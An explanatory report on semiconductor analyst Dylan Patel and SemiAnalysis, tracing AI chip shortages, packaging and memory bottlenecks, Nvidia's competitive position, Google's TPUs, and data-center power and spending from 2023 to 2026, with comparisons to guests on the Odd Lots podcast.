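# Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis and the Odd Lots podcast on AI chips and compute (2023–2025)

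## Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis and the Odd Lots podcast

Dylan Patel is an American semiconductor analyst and the founder and chief executive of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI chips and the data centers that house them. He started it in 2020 as a one-man blog. By mid-2026 it had about 90 staff, and chipmakers, cloud companies and hedge funds were paying for its estimates of how many AI chips the world makes, who gets them and what they cost to run. During the AI hardware boom of 2023 to 2025, AI companies at first could not buy enough chips, and then could not always find the electricity to run them. Patel explained both shortages to investors and engineers in his articles and many podcast interviews.

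Odd Lots, a Bloomberg podcast on finance and economics, also covered AI chips and compute between 2023 and 2025, with a range of guests. Searches by title and by guest found no listing, recording or transcript of an episode with Patel. This report therefore relies on his own articles and on interviews he gave elsewhere for his account, and checks it against what Odd Lots guests said.

### From a blog to a research firm

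Patel grew up in rural Georgia, where his parents ran a motel and later a gas station. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, an interview of June 30, 2026, he traced his interest in hardware to opening up a broken Xbox to repair it as a child. From age 12 he moderated online forums about phones and computer parts. Many people there preferred AMD's GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do many calculations at once and that AI companies now use to train and run models). Patel recalls arguing that Nvidia's were better because Nvidia got more performance out of a smaller chip and so kept a wider profit margin. In his later articles, he assesses chip designs in much the same way, by how they affect costs.

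He took degrees in unrelated subjects and worked for two years as a quantitative analyst at a small financial-risk firm while writing about chips anonymously. He has given two accounts, which may both be true, of why he started using his own name. He told Sequoia that an opponent in an online argument published his name in 2020, and that after three weeks of silence he decided to keep writing under it, posting the first two SemiAnalysis articles on his 24th birthday. In 2026, on the AI podcast Latent Space, he credited Doug O'Laughlin, who wrote a rival chip newsletter and kept telling him to use his own name and charge for his work. O'Laughlin later joined SemiAnalysis.

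Patel got consulting work through the blog and spent the earnings on travel. From late 2021 through 2024 he had no fixed home and went to more than 40 conferences a year, including NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and a gathering of about 300 chemical specialists in Japan. He estimated that he understood about a tenth of the talks at his first conference on lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, and about three quarters at his third.

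SemiAnalysis (2024) advertised more than 200,000 newsletter subscribers, and Longport's *Both Analyst and Investor* put the number above 250,000 in 2026. Longport also reported that the firm expected more than $100 million in revenue that year, up from $20 million the year before. When Sequoia's Shaun Maguire raised the $100 million figure, Patel joked about it without confirming it.

### Where the numbers come from

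Much of what SemiAnalysis sells starts with conversations. Patel told Sequoia that research papers describe what a laboratory has achieved but not what factories are doing today, so he asks people who work in those factories. They tell him which company supplies which, even when neither has disclosed it, or roughly what a chemical costs and how much of it a machine uses. One contact in Japan told him that a fire in the 1980s at the only factory making a certain chemical had doubled or tripled the price of memory.

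The firm then feeds such details into models. SemiAnalysis says it builds its forecast of AI chip shipments from the bottom up, using the equipment factories need, the silicon wafers they start and the packaging they order. For example, if a hypothetical packaging line can handle 1,000 wafers a month and each wafer yields 30 finished chips, the line can ship at most 30,000 chips a month, less those that fail testing. Anyone who knows how many such lines a manufacturer has ordered can estimate a chip designer's sales before the designer reports them. The method's weakness is that errors multiply. If the estimates for wafers and yield are each 10 percent too high, the forecast overstates shipments by 21 percent.

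A separate model covers more than 6,500 data-center buildings, including the power each one draws, who leases it and how much of its planned capacity is running. The firm uses satellite images to follow construction. Each model serves as a check on the other. If the chips a company has apparently bought would need more electricity than its buildings can supply, either the chips are in storage or one of the estimates is wrong.

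InferenceX, the firm's public benchmark, runs current AI models every day on about 15 types of chip and records how many tokens (words or pieces of words) each system produces. A system can answer one user quickly or many users slowly. Patel gave Sequoia a hypothetical example: the same hardware might serve 100 users at 10 tokens a second each, 1,000 in all, or a single user at perhaps 250. A vendor can make its own chip look better by comparing its best configuration with a rival's poor one. InferenceX tests many configurations of each chip, plots the best results as a curve and publishes the settings so that outsiders can repeat the run.

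### Who pays for the research

SemiAnalysis says its clients include hedge funds, private equity and venture capital firms, government agencies, hyperscalers (the largest cloud and data-center operators, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta) and neoclouds (newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out GPUs). Most newsletter subscribers pay nothing and a minority pay $500 a year, according to Longport, so the larger sums come from reports and data sold to investors and to teams inside companies such as Nvidia. In 2024, SemiAnalysis' *Book a meeting with Dylan Patel* listed an hour of his time at $2,500.

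The benchmark also depends on the industry. CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI have contributed computing equipment, which Patel valued at over $50 million in June 2026. Nvidia and AMD help with the testing. By August, the benchmark ran on more than 1,000 chips, according to AI Engineer's *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research*.

In 2026 the firm also moved closer to the stock market. AI Engineer records a research partnership with the exchange-traded fund manager Tema ETFs, with a set of funds planned. In September SemiAnalysis bought Citrini Research, an investment newsletter whose report on AI and white-collar jobs had set off a fall in software shares earlier in the year, 董 wrote in *本轮AI牛市两大“网红”合并！SemiAnalysis收购Citrini* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Brown's profile for The Information, *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed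 Sway in Silicon Valley*, called Patel a hybrid of media, tech and investing. Longport observed that Patel himself draws the line between analyst and investor. He is also a heavy customer of the AI companies he covers. 张 reported in *SemiAnalysis最新访谈* that SemiAnalysis was spending on AI at a rate of about $11 million a year by July 2026.

None of this makes his numbers wrong, and some of it should make them better. A hedge fund that buys a count of chip shipments loses money if the count is too high or too low. The clients also have competing interests, since Nvidia sells GPUs and several hyperscalers design chips to replace them. But nearly all of them need AI hardware to stay important, and so does SemiAnalysis, whose income rose about fivefold in a year of record spending. A firm in that position would lose money by concluding that the boom was ending. Its sources have interests as well,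 and a supplier who talks to Patel can choose what to leave out.

How far to trust Patel therefore depends on the kind of claim he is making. Other engineers can rerun a benchmark. The evidence behind a shipment estimate is largely private when SemiAnalysis publishes it, but readers can later check the estimate against Nvidia's reported sales. His forecasts of who will win, or of how long a shortage will last, deserve the most caution, because they draw on the same private evidence and bear most directly on his clients' bets. Competent outsiders have disputed his work before. Summify's *Dylan Patel*, a machine-made index of podcast mentions, lists a Latent Space episode in which discussion of a SemiAnalysis post on the market for running AI models turned up errors. The guests came from Together AI, which sells that service and so had a stake in the answer.

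### Odd Lots and the interviews

Bloomberg journalists Joe Weisenthal and Tracy Alloway host Odd Lots. The show had run for 11 years and 1,221 episodes by June 2026, according to Rephonic's *Odd Lots*, and its guests range from central bankers to a pub owner. The hosts tend to start from what they do not know. Odd Lots' *Transcript* of an early conversation about AI, with the Bernstein semiconductor analyst Stacy Rasgon, begins with Weisenthal listing the four things he thinks he understands about AI and chips. He then asks why a chip designed for video games should suit AI, and invites Rasgon to tell him if the question is flawed. When Rasgon answers that both jobs come down to matrix multiplication, Weisenthal interrupts to ask what that is. (It is a way of combining two grids of numbers, and a GPU can do many of the steps at the same time.) Alloway then asks how machine learning works.

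Questions like these make a specialist explain the mechanism before giving an opinion, which helps anyone comparing experts. The show returned to chips often. Metacast's *Odd Lots* lists a CoreWeave executive in June 2024 and, six weeks later, the founders of MatX, a startup designing a chip to compete with Nvidia's. CoreWeave co-founder Brannin McBee returned in 2026, three years after his first appearance, for Odd Lots' *How CoreWeave Sees the Market for Compute Right Now*. Ray Wang, Patel's colleague at SemiAnalysis, appeared on February 16, 2026, in Odd Lots' *Ray Wang on How AI Is Causing DRAM Prices to Surge*.

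Patel's own interviews are on other shows. The main one from 2023 is "The State of Silicon and the GPU Poors" on Latent Space. In April 2024, Schneider (2024) hosted him and O'Laughlin on *ChinaTalk* to discuss Intel and Nvidia, and on October 2 he spent more than two hours explaining the industry on the Dwarkesh Podcast (Metacast, *Dylan Patel & Jon (Asianometry)*, 2024). The venture capital firm a16z posted *Dylan Patel* (Patel, Price-Wright and colleagues, 2025) on August 19, 2025, and in September he appeared on Invest Like the Best, in a conversation that The Singju Post transcribed. His later views come from the 2026 interviews with Latent Space and Sequoia, two more with the Dwarkesh Podcast on March 13 and August 25, and an October 23 panel with Rasgon.

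Few of these hosts had much reason to challenge him. Sequoia and a16z invest in AI companies, and the March 2026 Dwarkesh episode opens with a joke about a roommate teaching semiconductors.

### From chip design to data center

Nvidia, AMD and Google design AI chips but outsource the manufacturing, mostly to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC's factories print the circuits onto wafers, which are thin disks of silicon, and cut each wafer into separate processors. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

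Ordinary memory is too slow to keep the processor supplied with data, so memory makers such as SK Hynix and Samsung stack memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits right beside the processor. According to 李 in *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*, Rasgon told the October 2026 panel that HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as standard memory of the same capacity. Wang told Odd Lots that when memory makers shift wafers to HBM, phone and PC makers get less memory and pay more for it.

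TSMC next joins the processor and its HBM in one package, using a method called CoWoS. The package goes onto a substrate, a small board that connects it to the rest of the machine, and server makers wire many packages together in racks. A data center supplies the racks with power, cooling and network links. The largest sites are now measured in gigawatts, or billions of watts. An H100, the Nvidia GPU that AI companies competed to buy in 2023, draws up to 700 watts, and about twice that with its share of the surrounding equipment. At that rate, one gigawatt would power roughly 700,000 H100s.

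Output along this chain can rise only as fast as its slowest part, which may be cheap. In the March 2026 Dwarkesh interview, Patel compared the cost of a gigawatt of AI computing, roughly $50 billion, with that of three and a half EUV machines, about $1.2 billion. Money for the data center does not help if the machines do not exist, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Patel told Latent Space that the tightest constraint had moved from CoWoS in 2023 to data centers and power in 2024 and 2025, and then to chip factories from 2026. His colleagues Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) made the same case about factories in March 2026 in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, which described shortages of TSMC's advanced wafers and of memory. On Odd Lots, McBee listed chips, but also electricity and transformers, which step grid power down to a usable voltage.

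### Training and inference

AI companies use these chips to train models and to run them for users, which is called inference. Rasgon explained the difference to Odd Lots by describing a box with a slot for pictures, a display that reads "cat" or "not a cat", and a billion knobs on the side. To train the box, someone feeds in a picture whose answer they already know, compares the display with that answer, and adjusts the knobs to shrink the error. Backpropagation is the procedure for calculating how far to turn each knob. After enough pictures, the box is accurate and the knobs stay fixed. Inference is using the trained box to label new pictures.

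The knobs are the model's parameters, and Rasgon gave ChatGPT 175 billion of them, with about 3 × 10²³ operations to train it. A common rule of thumb gives the same figure. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, its model of that size, on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³

Running the finished model takes only about two operations per parameter per token. But inference continues for as long as the model is in use, and on these numbers it takes more compute in total than training did once the model has processed about 900 billion tokens.

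Rasgon also relayed an estimate of $80 million for training ChatGPT once, based on 10,000 older Nvidia GPUs at about $8,000 each, though Bernstein's own estimate was 3,000 or 4,000 GPUs. The $80 million is the purchase price of the hardware, which its owner can use again. Weisenthal said the amount did not sound like much, since plenty of companies could afford it. Rasgon agreed, and expected inference to be the bigger business for chipmakers because it grows with every question users ask.

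Dylan Patel told Sequoia in 2026 that inference would become a bigger market than oil. Two months later, he discussed a shift in the other direction on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Dylan Patel*, summarized the shift as a move from inference back to training as AI systems come closer to improving themselves.

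## 2023: the GPU shortage and Nvidia's lead

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI labs, cloud companies and governments all tried to buy Nvidia's H100 within a few months of one another. Nvidia's output was rising fast, but demand rose faster. In The Inside View's *Dylan Patel on the Deep Learning Supply Chain*, a 2023 interview, Patel estimated that Nvidia would ship more data-center computing power that year than in its entire history before then. On July 5, Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) reported in *AI Capacity Constraints* that H100s were sold out until early 2024, although Nvidia was working up to more than 400,000 a quarter. OpenAI lacked the GPUs to release models that could handle images or longer documents. Some of the demand looked speculative to Patel, Xie and Wong, since companies with no proven use for GPUs were buying them to avoid falling behind. ByteDance, the owner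 of TikTok, was reportedly ordering over $1 billion of the versions Nvidia made for China.

### Why Nvidia could not make enough H100s

The processor in an H100 is a little over an inch on each side and has six memory positions beside it. In the standard version, five hold 16-gigabyte HBM stacks, and the sixth holds a blank piece of silicon for structural support. All of these sit on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon that carries the wiring between them. Patel and his co-authors examined the parts one at a time to find which was delaying the rest.

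Processors were plentiful because phone and PC sales had slumped and TSMC was using less than 70 percent of its capacity for chips of that generation. Nvidia ordered wafers well ahead, and TSMC stored the nearly finished wafers until packaging capacity was available.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was in shorter supply. SK Hynix made over 95 percent of the type that most H100s used. Samsung did not expect to ship its own version until the second half of the year, and Micron was still struggling with the previous generation.

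The article called CoWoS, the packaging step, "the real bottleneck". Each HBM stack exchanges data with the processor over 1,024 parallel connections, 16 times as many as an ordinary memory module has. A circuit board cannot carry wiring that dense, so nearly every leading AI chip needed an interposer, and TSMC packaged nearly all of those chips. The slump in phones and PCs freed little CoWoS capacity, because AI chips already took up most of it. They had used up the spare capacity by the end of March.

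TSMC and Nvidia both attributed the shortage to packaging. "It is not the shortage of AI chips," TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said in remarks quoted in AnandTech's *TSMC*. Liu blamed limited capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's packaging technology, said the company could meet about 80 percent of its customers' needs, and expected relief in a year and a half. Charlie Boyle, an Nvidia vice president, also blamed packaging and denied that Nvidia had misjudged demand, according to TrendForce's *AI GPU Bottleneck Explained* (2023). The founders of the chip startup MatX told Odd Lots in 2024 that TSMC had sized its packaging lines for a smaller market. They added that manufacturers tend to build too little capacity because they cannot recover the cost of an idle factory.

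Reported packaging figures are consistent with SemiAnalysis's estimate of H100 output. TSMC planned to go from 8,000 CoWoS wafers a month to 11,000 by the end of 2023 and at least 14,500 a year later, and Nvidia had booked 40 percent of the capacity, according to 3D InCites' *IFTLE 563 Is CoWoS Capacity Causing a GPU Shortage* (2023). Nvidia's share of 11,000 wafers would be 4,400 a month. To ship 400,000 H100s a quarter, or about 133,000 a month, it would need about 30 packages per wafer, which is about as many as fit. At the old rate of 8,000 wafers, the same share would have produced only about 96,000 H100s a month. Three weeks after the first article, Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) wrote in *AI Expansion* that they expected GPU shortages to last through the second quarter of 2024.

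In the meantime, Nvidia decided who got the chips. Patel told The Inside View that Nvidia was giving each large customer a share and telling it to wait for more, rather than raising prices. He guessed that Meta would get 30,000 to 40,000 of the roughly 400,000 H100s in the third quarter, and that OpenAI would get about as many through Microsoft. Nvidia had also invested in Inflection, an AI startup that was due to receive 22,000 GPUs. In Patel's view, Nvidia was glad to take 5,000 GPUs from each of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon if that created another long-term buyer.

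### "GPU rich" and "GPU poor"

*Google Gemini Eats The World* (Patel and Nishball, August 28, 2023) divided the industry by access to these chips. The "GPU rich" were a handful of firms with more than 20,000 H100s or A100s (the previous Nvidia model), where a single researcher could use hundreds or thousands for a side project. The article named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, X and Meta. Nearly everyone else was "GPU poor", including well-known companies like Hugging Face, Databricks and Together, which had thousands of GPUs at most. In Latent Space's *The State of Silicon and the GPU Poors*, Patel recalled someone at a startup boasting of 512 H100s on order. By his production figures, Nvidia was getting that many from its suppliers every two and a half hours.

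In the article, Patel and Nishball complained that the GPU poor were wasting their time. Many open-source developers were fine-tuning small models, which means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples. They used gaming GPUs with too little memory and aimed at public leaderboards that rewarded style over accuracy. Patel and Nishball told them to build better tests and much larger training datasets, and to adopt speculative decoding and sparse models, which the big labs already used. A sparse model, or mixture of experts, uses only some of its parameters for each token.

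Patel's arithmetic on Latent Space shows why these techniques suit people with weak hardware. To write one token, a chip has to read every parameter the model uses. Meta's Llama 70B has 70 billion, or 70 gigabytes at one byte each, so writing 30 tokens a second means reading 2,100 gigabytes a second. An H100 can read up to 3,350 gigabytes a second, but a phone can read only about 50, which is less than one token a second even if the model fitted in its memory. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once, so one reading of the parameters can yield several tokens. Together had developed a related method called Medusa, and Patel thought a single server with eight GPUs had probably been enough to develop it.

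The advice on sparse models has aged well. DeepSeek's models, which were among the best-known open models when Patel spoke to Sequoia in 2026, are mixtures of experts. His prediction about Google has a more mixed record. The article called Google the most compute-rich firm in the world, thanks to its own AI chip, the TPU, and expected it to overtake GPT-4 by a wide margin. By November 2025, SemiAnalysis ranked Google's Gemini 3 as one of the two best models in the world. Nine months later, after Google replaced the leadership of Google DeepMind, the lab that makes Gemini, *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) described the lab's "long term failure".

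Patel's sympathy for open-source developers also shaped what he told Latent Space about AI safety. He called safety important and gave two examples of possible harm. A chatbot playing a girlfriend could radicalize some of the tens of millions of men who will stay single because men outnumber women, or a model could help someone make something they believed was harmless that then wiped out humanity. But he thought the leading labs were relying on secrecy, or "security through obscurity", and that this never works. He argued that if developers worked in the open, more people would discover what fails and how to align models better. "Security through obscurity" is a term from computer security, where publishing a flaw lets everyone repair it. The argument for openness is weaker for his second example, because a developer cannot repair or recall a model that people have already downloaded.

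### McBee's million GPUs

Brannin McBee of CoreWeave, which began by mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum with GPUs, described the shortage from the seller's side in the 2023 Odd Lots episode *Here Are the Actual Mechanics Behind Powering AI*. He said that in 2022 CoreWeave could order servers and have them running in four to six weeks. By the time of the episode, he was telling customers who wanted 4,000 GPUs to wait until the first or second quarter of 2024. CoreWeave saved one customer about eight weeks by buying fans and power supplies before the contract was signed. Few data centers could power and cool such dense equipment, so buyers who had chips might still have nowhere to run them.

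McBee expected the shortage to worsen once companies began selling the models they had trained. He described an unnamed company that had trained a model on about 10,000 A100s and that he understood would need about a million GPUs within two years of launch to serve its users. The big cloud companies and CoreWeave together had about 500,000 GPUs at the end of 2022, and he expected them to have about a million by the end of 2023, so a single successful model could occupy all of them.

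He did not explain where the ratio of 100 to 1 came from, and CoreWeave was raising money to buy GPUs. A rough check suggests that it was too high for the chatbots of 2023. An A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second. Suppose that a million of them run a model of GPT-3's size, 175 billion parameters, at a tenth of that speed. At two operations per parameter for each token, they would produce:

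1,000,000 × 31.2 trillion ÷ (2 × 175 billion) ≈ 89 million tokens a second

That is about 7.7 trillion tokens a day, or 77,000 for each of 100 million daily users, the length of a short novel. A company would need that much hardware only if it offered a far larger model or had users who wanted far more than conversation.

Demand did reach the scale McBee predicted, but for whole companies rather than single models. In October 2025 Anthropic and Google confirmed a deal for up to a million TPUs, each several times as fast as an A100. Anthropic uses such chips for both training and inference, and for more than one model, so the order does not confirm his ratio. Efficiency gains are also evidence against it. Patel told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that the cost of a given quality of model had been falling about 60-fold a year. But McBee was right that supply would stay short for years. In 2026 Chiam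 and colleagues still described a shortage, by then of memory and factory capacity.

### What Nvidia's lead consisted of

Nvidia sold most of the scarce chips. On the investing podcast BG2 in December 2024, Patel estimated that about 70 percent of all AI workloads ran on Nvidia's chips and 28 percent on Google's, which Google mostly used itself, according to *Long form Interview with Dylan Patel*, a listener's summary. He put Nvidia's share of workloads on chips that companies bought at 98 percent. He credited Nvidia's software, hardware and networking, and in 2023 he had also stressed its claims on suppliers.

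Nvidia's hardware lead began with a bet on large amounts of fast memory beside the processor, which models grew to need. Startups such as Graphcore and Cerebras relied instead on memory built into the processor, which is very fast but takes up a lot of space. Graphcore also had a larger amount outside the processor, but reading it was much slower. Even Cerebras, whose chip is as big as a wafer, had room for only 40 gigabytes, while Llama 70B needs 70. Patel told Latent Space that AMD's upcoming MI300 would slightly outperform the H100, but that it cost more than twice as much to make and that Nvidia would soon have a better chip.

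Networking matters because no single GPU can train a large model. Thousands of GPUs split the work and keep exchanging partial results, and a slow link leaves them idle. McBee said that a cluster of 16,000 H100s needed 48,000 connections and more than 500 miles of optical fiber. CoreWeave used InfiniBand, a high-speed system that Nvidia sells, while older cloud providers mostly used ordinary Ethernet. Other companies also had networking expertise. Patel considered Broadcom the world's leading networking company, and Broadcom was helping Google design the TPU.

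CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. McBee pointed out that almost all machine-learning projects on the code-sharing site GitHub referred to it, after Nvidia had spent some 15 years courting researchers. A company that switches to another chip may have to rewrite and retune code that already runs well on Nvidia's. That work is expensive for a small company, but a lab that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on chips can afford the engineers to do it.

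The claims on suppliers affected even the largest labs. Patel estimated in 2023 that Nvidia had a little more than half of the world's capacity for HBM and large advanced processors, Google had about 30 percent, and AMD, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta shared the rest. A rival could have designed a better chip that year and still been unable to have it made in large numbers. Nvidia's supply advantage, unlike the one it gets from CUDA, shrinks whenever suppliers catch up with demand.

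### The case for a chip that does one thing

MatX's founders, Reiner Pope and Mike Gunter, thought the versatility of Nvidia's chips was also a weakness. Both had worked at Google, Pope on language models and Gunter on the TPU. They told Odd Lots in August 2024 that a GPU devotes some of its silicon to games, small models and other jobs. Their chip would use as much of its silicon as possible to multiply the very large matrices in language models, and would perform poorly on everything else.

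MatX's founders thought Nvidia could not simply copy them. Programs written with CUDA rely on certain circuits, such as those that manage many small tasks at once and give them flexible access to memory. Nvidia has to keep those circuits or break its customers' software. Gunter said Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called compatibility the company's one non-negotiable rule. MatX wanted customers who would put up with unfamiliar software to save on hardware. Besides OpenAI, the founders counted 10 to 15 labs that spent many times more on computing than on engineers.

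Nvidia's new Blackwell chip gave two to four times as much computing per dollar as the H100's generation, and MatX's founders thought a newcomer had to beat Blackwell by at least two or three times. A startup also needs about three years to ship a chip, and by then Nvidia has another. If that chip improved on Blackwell as much as Blackwell had on the H100's generation, MatX would have to offer 4 to 12 times as much computing per dollar as Blackwell. The founders acknowledged that a design error that reached the factory could delay the chip by four months and cost $30 million. A change in AI models could be worse, for example if developers moved from about a hundred layers of large matrices to thousands of layers of small ones. Patel had already told Latent Space that MatX's bets were more rational than those of the first AI chip startups, though he would not predict success.

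Pope and Gunter had left Google because it seemed unlikely to build such a chip. The TPU had to serve search and advertising, which earned Google's money and used different kinds of models. According to *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), Google later designed the two latest TPU generations with language models in mind.

### Nvidia's customers become its rivals

By November 2025 Google was also selling TPUs to other companies. Anthropic was to buy 400,000 of its million outright and rent the rest through Google's cloud. Patel and his co-authors put the rent at $1.60 per chip per hour and compared it with the cost of Nvidia's GB300 system. The result depends on how much of its rated speed each chip achieves in practice. They assumed 30 percent for Nvidia and calculated that the TPU would break even at 19 percent. Rated speed on a TPU therefore costs 19/30, or about 63 percent, of what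 it costs on the GB300. They expected Anthropic, which employs former Google compiler experts, to reach 40 percent:

0.63 × 30/40 ≈ 0.48

This is their headline saving of about 52 percent. If both chips reached 30 percent, the saving would be 37 percent. The other 15 points or so depend on a guess about how skilled Anthropic's engineers are, and a company without such engineers might save nothing.

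Google had caught up in networking too. Nvidia's fast link connected 72 GPUs through switches, while Google could connect up to 9,216 TPUs. Each TPU was wired to six neighbors, so data might have to pass through other chips. Software was still Google's weak point. Far fewer outside developers knew the TPU, and Google had not published its compiler's code, which made faults hard to trace.

Even so, Patel and colleagues estimated that the threat of TPUs had saved OpenAI about 30 percent on its Nvidia systems before it installed a single TPU. In their account, Nvidia would rather invest in its customers than cut its prices. They also noted that CoreWeave and other neoclouds with Nvidia as a shareholder had good reason not to offer rival chips.

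In 2026 Patel gave Sequoia Capital a new explanation of Nvidia's hold on smaller customers. He said AI models had become good at writing the low-level code that once tied developers to CUDA, so the language mattered less. The so-called CUDA advantage now came from open models designed to suit GPUs. A chip multiplies matrices in blocks of a fixed size, and a model whose matrices fit those blocks badly leaves part of the chip unused. DeepSeek chose the dimensions of its V3 model to suit the H100's generation, and Patel said TPUs run DeepSeek's models poorly. A company that builds on such a model will choose Nvidia even if it writes no CUDA code.

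Huang disagreed in an April 2026 interview, arguing that programmability and the depth of Nvidia's ecosystem were still the real advantage, according to The Transcript Desk's *Jensen Huang*. Google could test the two views by releasing first-rate open models designed for TPUs. Patel expects companies using them would then rent or buy TPUs, while most would stay with Nvidia if Huang is right.

The largest labs are freer to choose among chips because they design their own models and write much of their own software. Patel told Sequoia that Anthropic trained mostly on TPUs and served its users largely on GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. OpenAI's sparser models suited Nvidia better. Kan and colleagues reported that by August 2026 Google Cloud's revenue was growing by more than 100 percent a year. For 2028, Patel loosely projected more than 10 million TPUs a year, worth over $100 billion, compared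 with $500 billion or more for Nvidia's GPUs.

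## 2024 and 2025: power, capital spending and the cost of compute

Some data centers were already short of power in 2023. In that year's CoreWeave episode of Odd Lots, Brannin McBee said that GPU servers draw about four times as much electricity as ordinary servers in the same floor space. In his example, a 10,000-square-foot room has 100 units of power, enough to fill it with ordinary servers. GPU servers would use all of that power in 2,500 square feet, so filling the room with them would take four times the electricity. Even those 2,500 square feet would be hard to cool, because they would give off as much heat as a whole room of ordinary servers. McBee said the problem had appeared in the previous eight weeks and would last a few quarters, but two years later it was one of the main limits on AI.

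### Why data centers ran short of power

By October 2024, chips were easier to get. On the Dwarkesh Podcast that month, Patel estimated that Nvidia had made close to six million H100-generation GPUs in two years, while the largest cluster had about 100,000. He expected data centers to limit AI more than chips would in 2025 and 2026, and chip factories to become a limit in 2026 or 2027.

Data centers used only 4 or 5 percent of US electricity, so the country had enough. The difficulty was getting several hundred megawatts to a single site, which takes substations, transformers and often a new power plant. US electricity demand had been flat for years, and the industries that make this equipment had shrunk. Patel said if customers wanted three times as much equipment, a supplier might deliver only 50 percent more in the first year.

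Labor and regulation caused further delays. In *Inside the Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout*, a September 30, 2025 interview on Invest Like The Best, Patel said wages had doubled for electricians willing to move to data-center sites. Grid operators in Texas and in PJM, which covers much of the Midwest and mid-Atlantic, were introducing rules that let them cut a large customer's power by half with one to three days' notice. The customer could switch to its own generators, but in some places air-pollution permits would limit them to about eight hours a month.

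The queue for grid connections makes demand look larger than it is. SemiAnalysis counted more than a terawatt of large projects waiting in the United States, up from over half a terawatt in December 2025. A terawatt is roughly the size of the US grid. Most of the projects were speculative, and many had neither financing nor equipment on order.

Some companies generated their own power instead of waiting. Elon Musk's xAI put 14 truck-mounted gas generators outside an old factory in Memphis, added batteries and tapped a nearby gas pipeline. CoreWeave was converting a cryptocurrency-mining site in Texas that had its own 300-megawatt gas plant. Patel estimated that only 180 to 200 megawatts would reach the chips, because cooling and other losses would take the rest. A hyperscaler's building would have delivered about 270. The site was still worth converting because it already had power.

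Large gas turbines had long waiting lists too, so builders turned to smaller machines. One company wired diesel truck engines together, and Nebius, a neocloud, used ship engines at a New Jersey site for Microsoft. In March 2026, Patel said in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that SemiAnalysis was tracking 16 makers of gas-fired generating equipment. He expected about half of the data-center capacity added at the end of the decade to have its own power supply.

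### What a gigawatt costs

These machines burn more fuel per unit of electricity than the best power plants do. A rough calculation for a site whose computing equipment draws one gigawatt around the clock shows why buyers accept that. According to 李, the cost of building such a site rose from about $40 billion in 2024 to more than $60 billion in late 2026. Assume that the owner has to recover $60 billion over five years:

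$60 billion ÷ 5 = $12 billion a year

Assume also that electricity costs $70 per megawatt-hour:

1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × $70 ≈ $0.6 billion a year

Cooling and other losses would add 20 to 30 percent, bringing the annual electricity bill to nearly $0.8 billion. If the price of electricity doubled, the owner would pay about $4 billion more over the five years. Leaving the finished site idle wastes $1 billion a month, so paying double for electricity costs about as much as waiting four months for a cheaper supply, and a grid connection can take far longer.

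The price of generating equipment has little effect on the total cost of a site. In the March 2026 interview, the host put the most efficient gas plants at about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel replied that buyers could pay as much as $3,500. For a one-gigawatt site, the difference is $2 billion, or about 3 percent of the total.

Patel's own figures for a single chip are consistent with this. He estimated that an H100 costs its owner $1.40 an hour over five years, and that doubling the price of power would raise this to $1.50. With its share of the surrounding equipment, an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, which at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour comes to 10 cents an hour.

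AI companies may value speed even more than the example suggests. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO*, estimated that getting capacity a month early would be worth $1.3 billion to Anthropic. All of these figures cover only the buyer's gains and spending, and leave out the harm to people who live near the engines and breathe the exhaust.

### Why hyperscalers kept spending

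In the October 2024 interview, Patel expected Microsoft's capital spending to reach about $80 billion the following year, with partners such as Oracle and CoreWeave spending about $30 billion more on its behalf. He thought a company could spend over $100 billion on chips alone in 2026. He also predicted that OpenAI would raise $50 billion to $100 billion within months. OpenAI announced a $110 billion round, but not until early 2026.

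Patel compared the hyperscalers' reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet because a mistaken unbeliever loses far more than a mistaken believer. A hyperscaler that builds too much wastes some of its profits, but one that builds too little could lose its whole business to a competitor if AI turns out as its enthusiasts expect.

The buildings were also a fairly cheap way to stay competitive. By Patel's estimate, servers make up about 80 percent of the cost of running a large cluster, and the building and electricity about 10 percent each. A company could therefore commit to buildings years ahead and decide later whether to fill them with chips. If demand fell short, it would have enough data centers for three to five years.

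Pausing data centers could be expensive. Patel told Invest Like The Best that Microsoft paused a number of them in late 2024, then changed its mind and agreed to rent GPUs from Nebius for about $19 billion. He expected at least $6 billion of that to be gross profit for Nebius.

The wager's weakness is that every competitor can make it at once. Patel conceded this in 2025 when discussing Britain's railway boom, and said that ten companies racing to build were bound to build too much at some point. He thought AI companies would overbuild if models stopped improving, and that a stop after another year of such spending would push the United States into recession.

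Jon Y, who runs the Asianometry channel on YouTube and was the other guest in October 2024, doubted that investors would wait. He thought everything depended on GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. Patel answered that revenue comes a year or two after the spending, so sales in 2025 and 2026 only had to justify the clusters of 2023 and early 2024. That is a fair point, but each round of spending was several times larger than the one before, and investors had to pay for it before they saw the results of the previous one.

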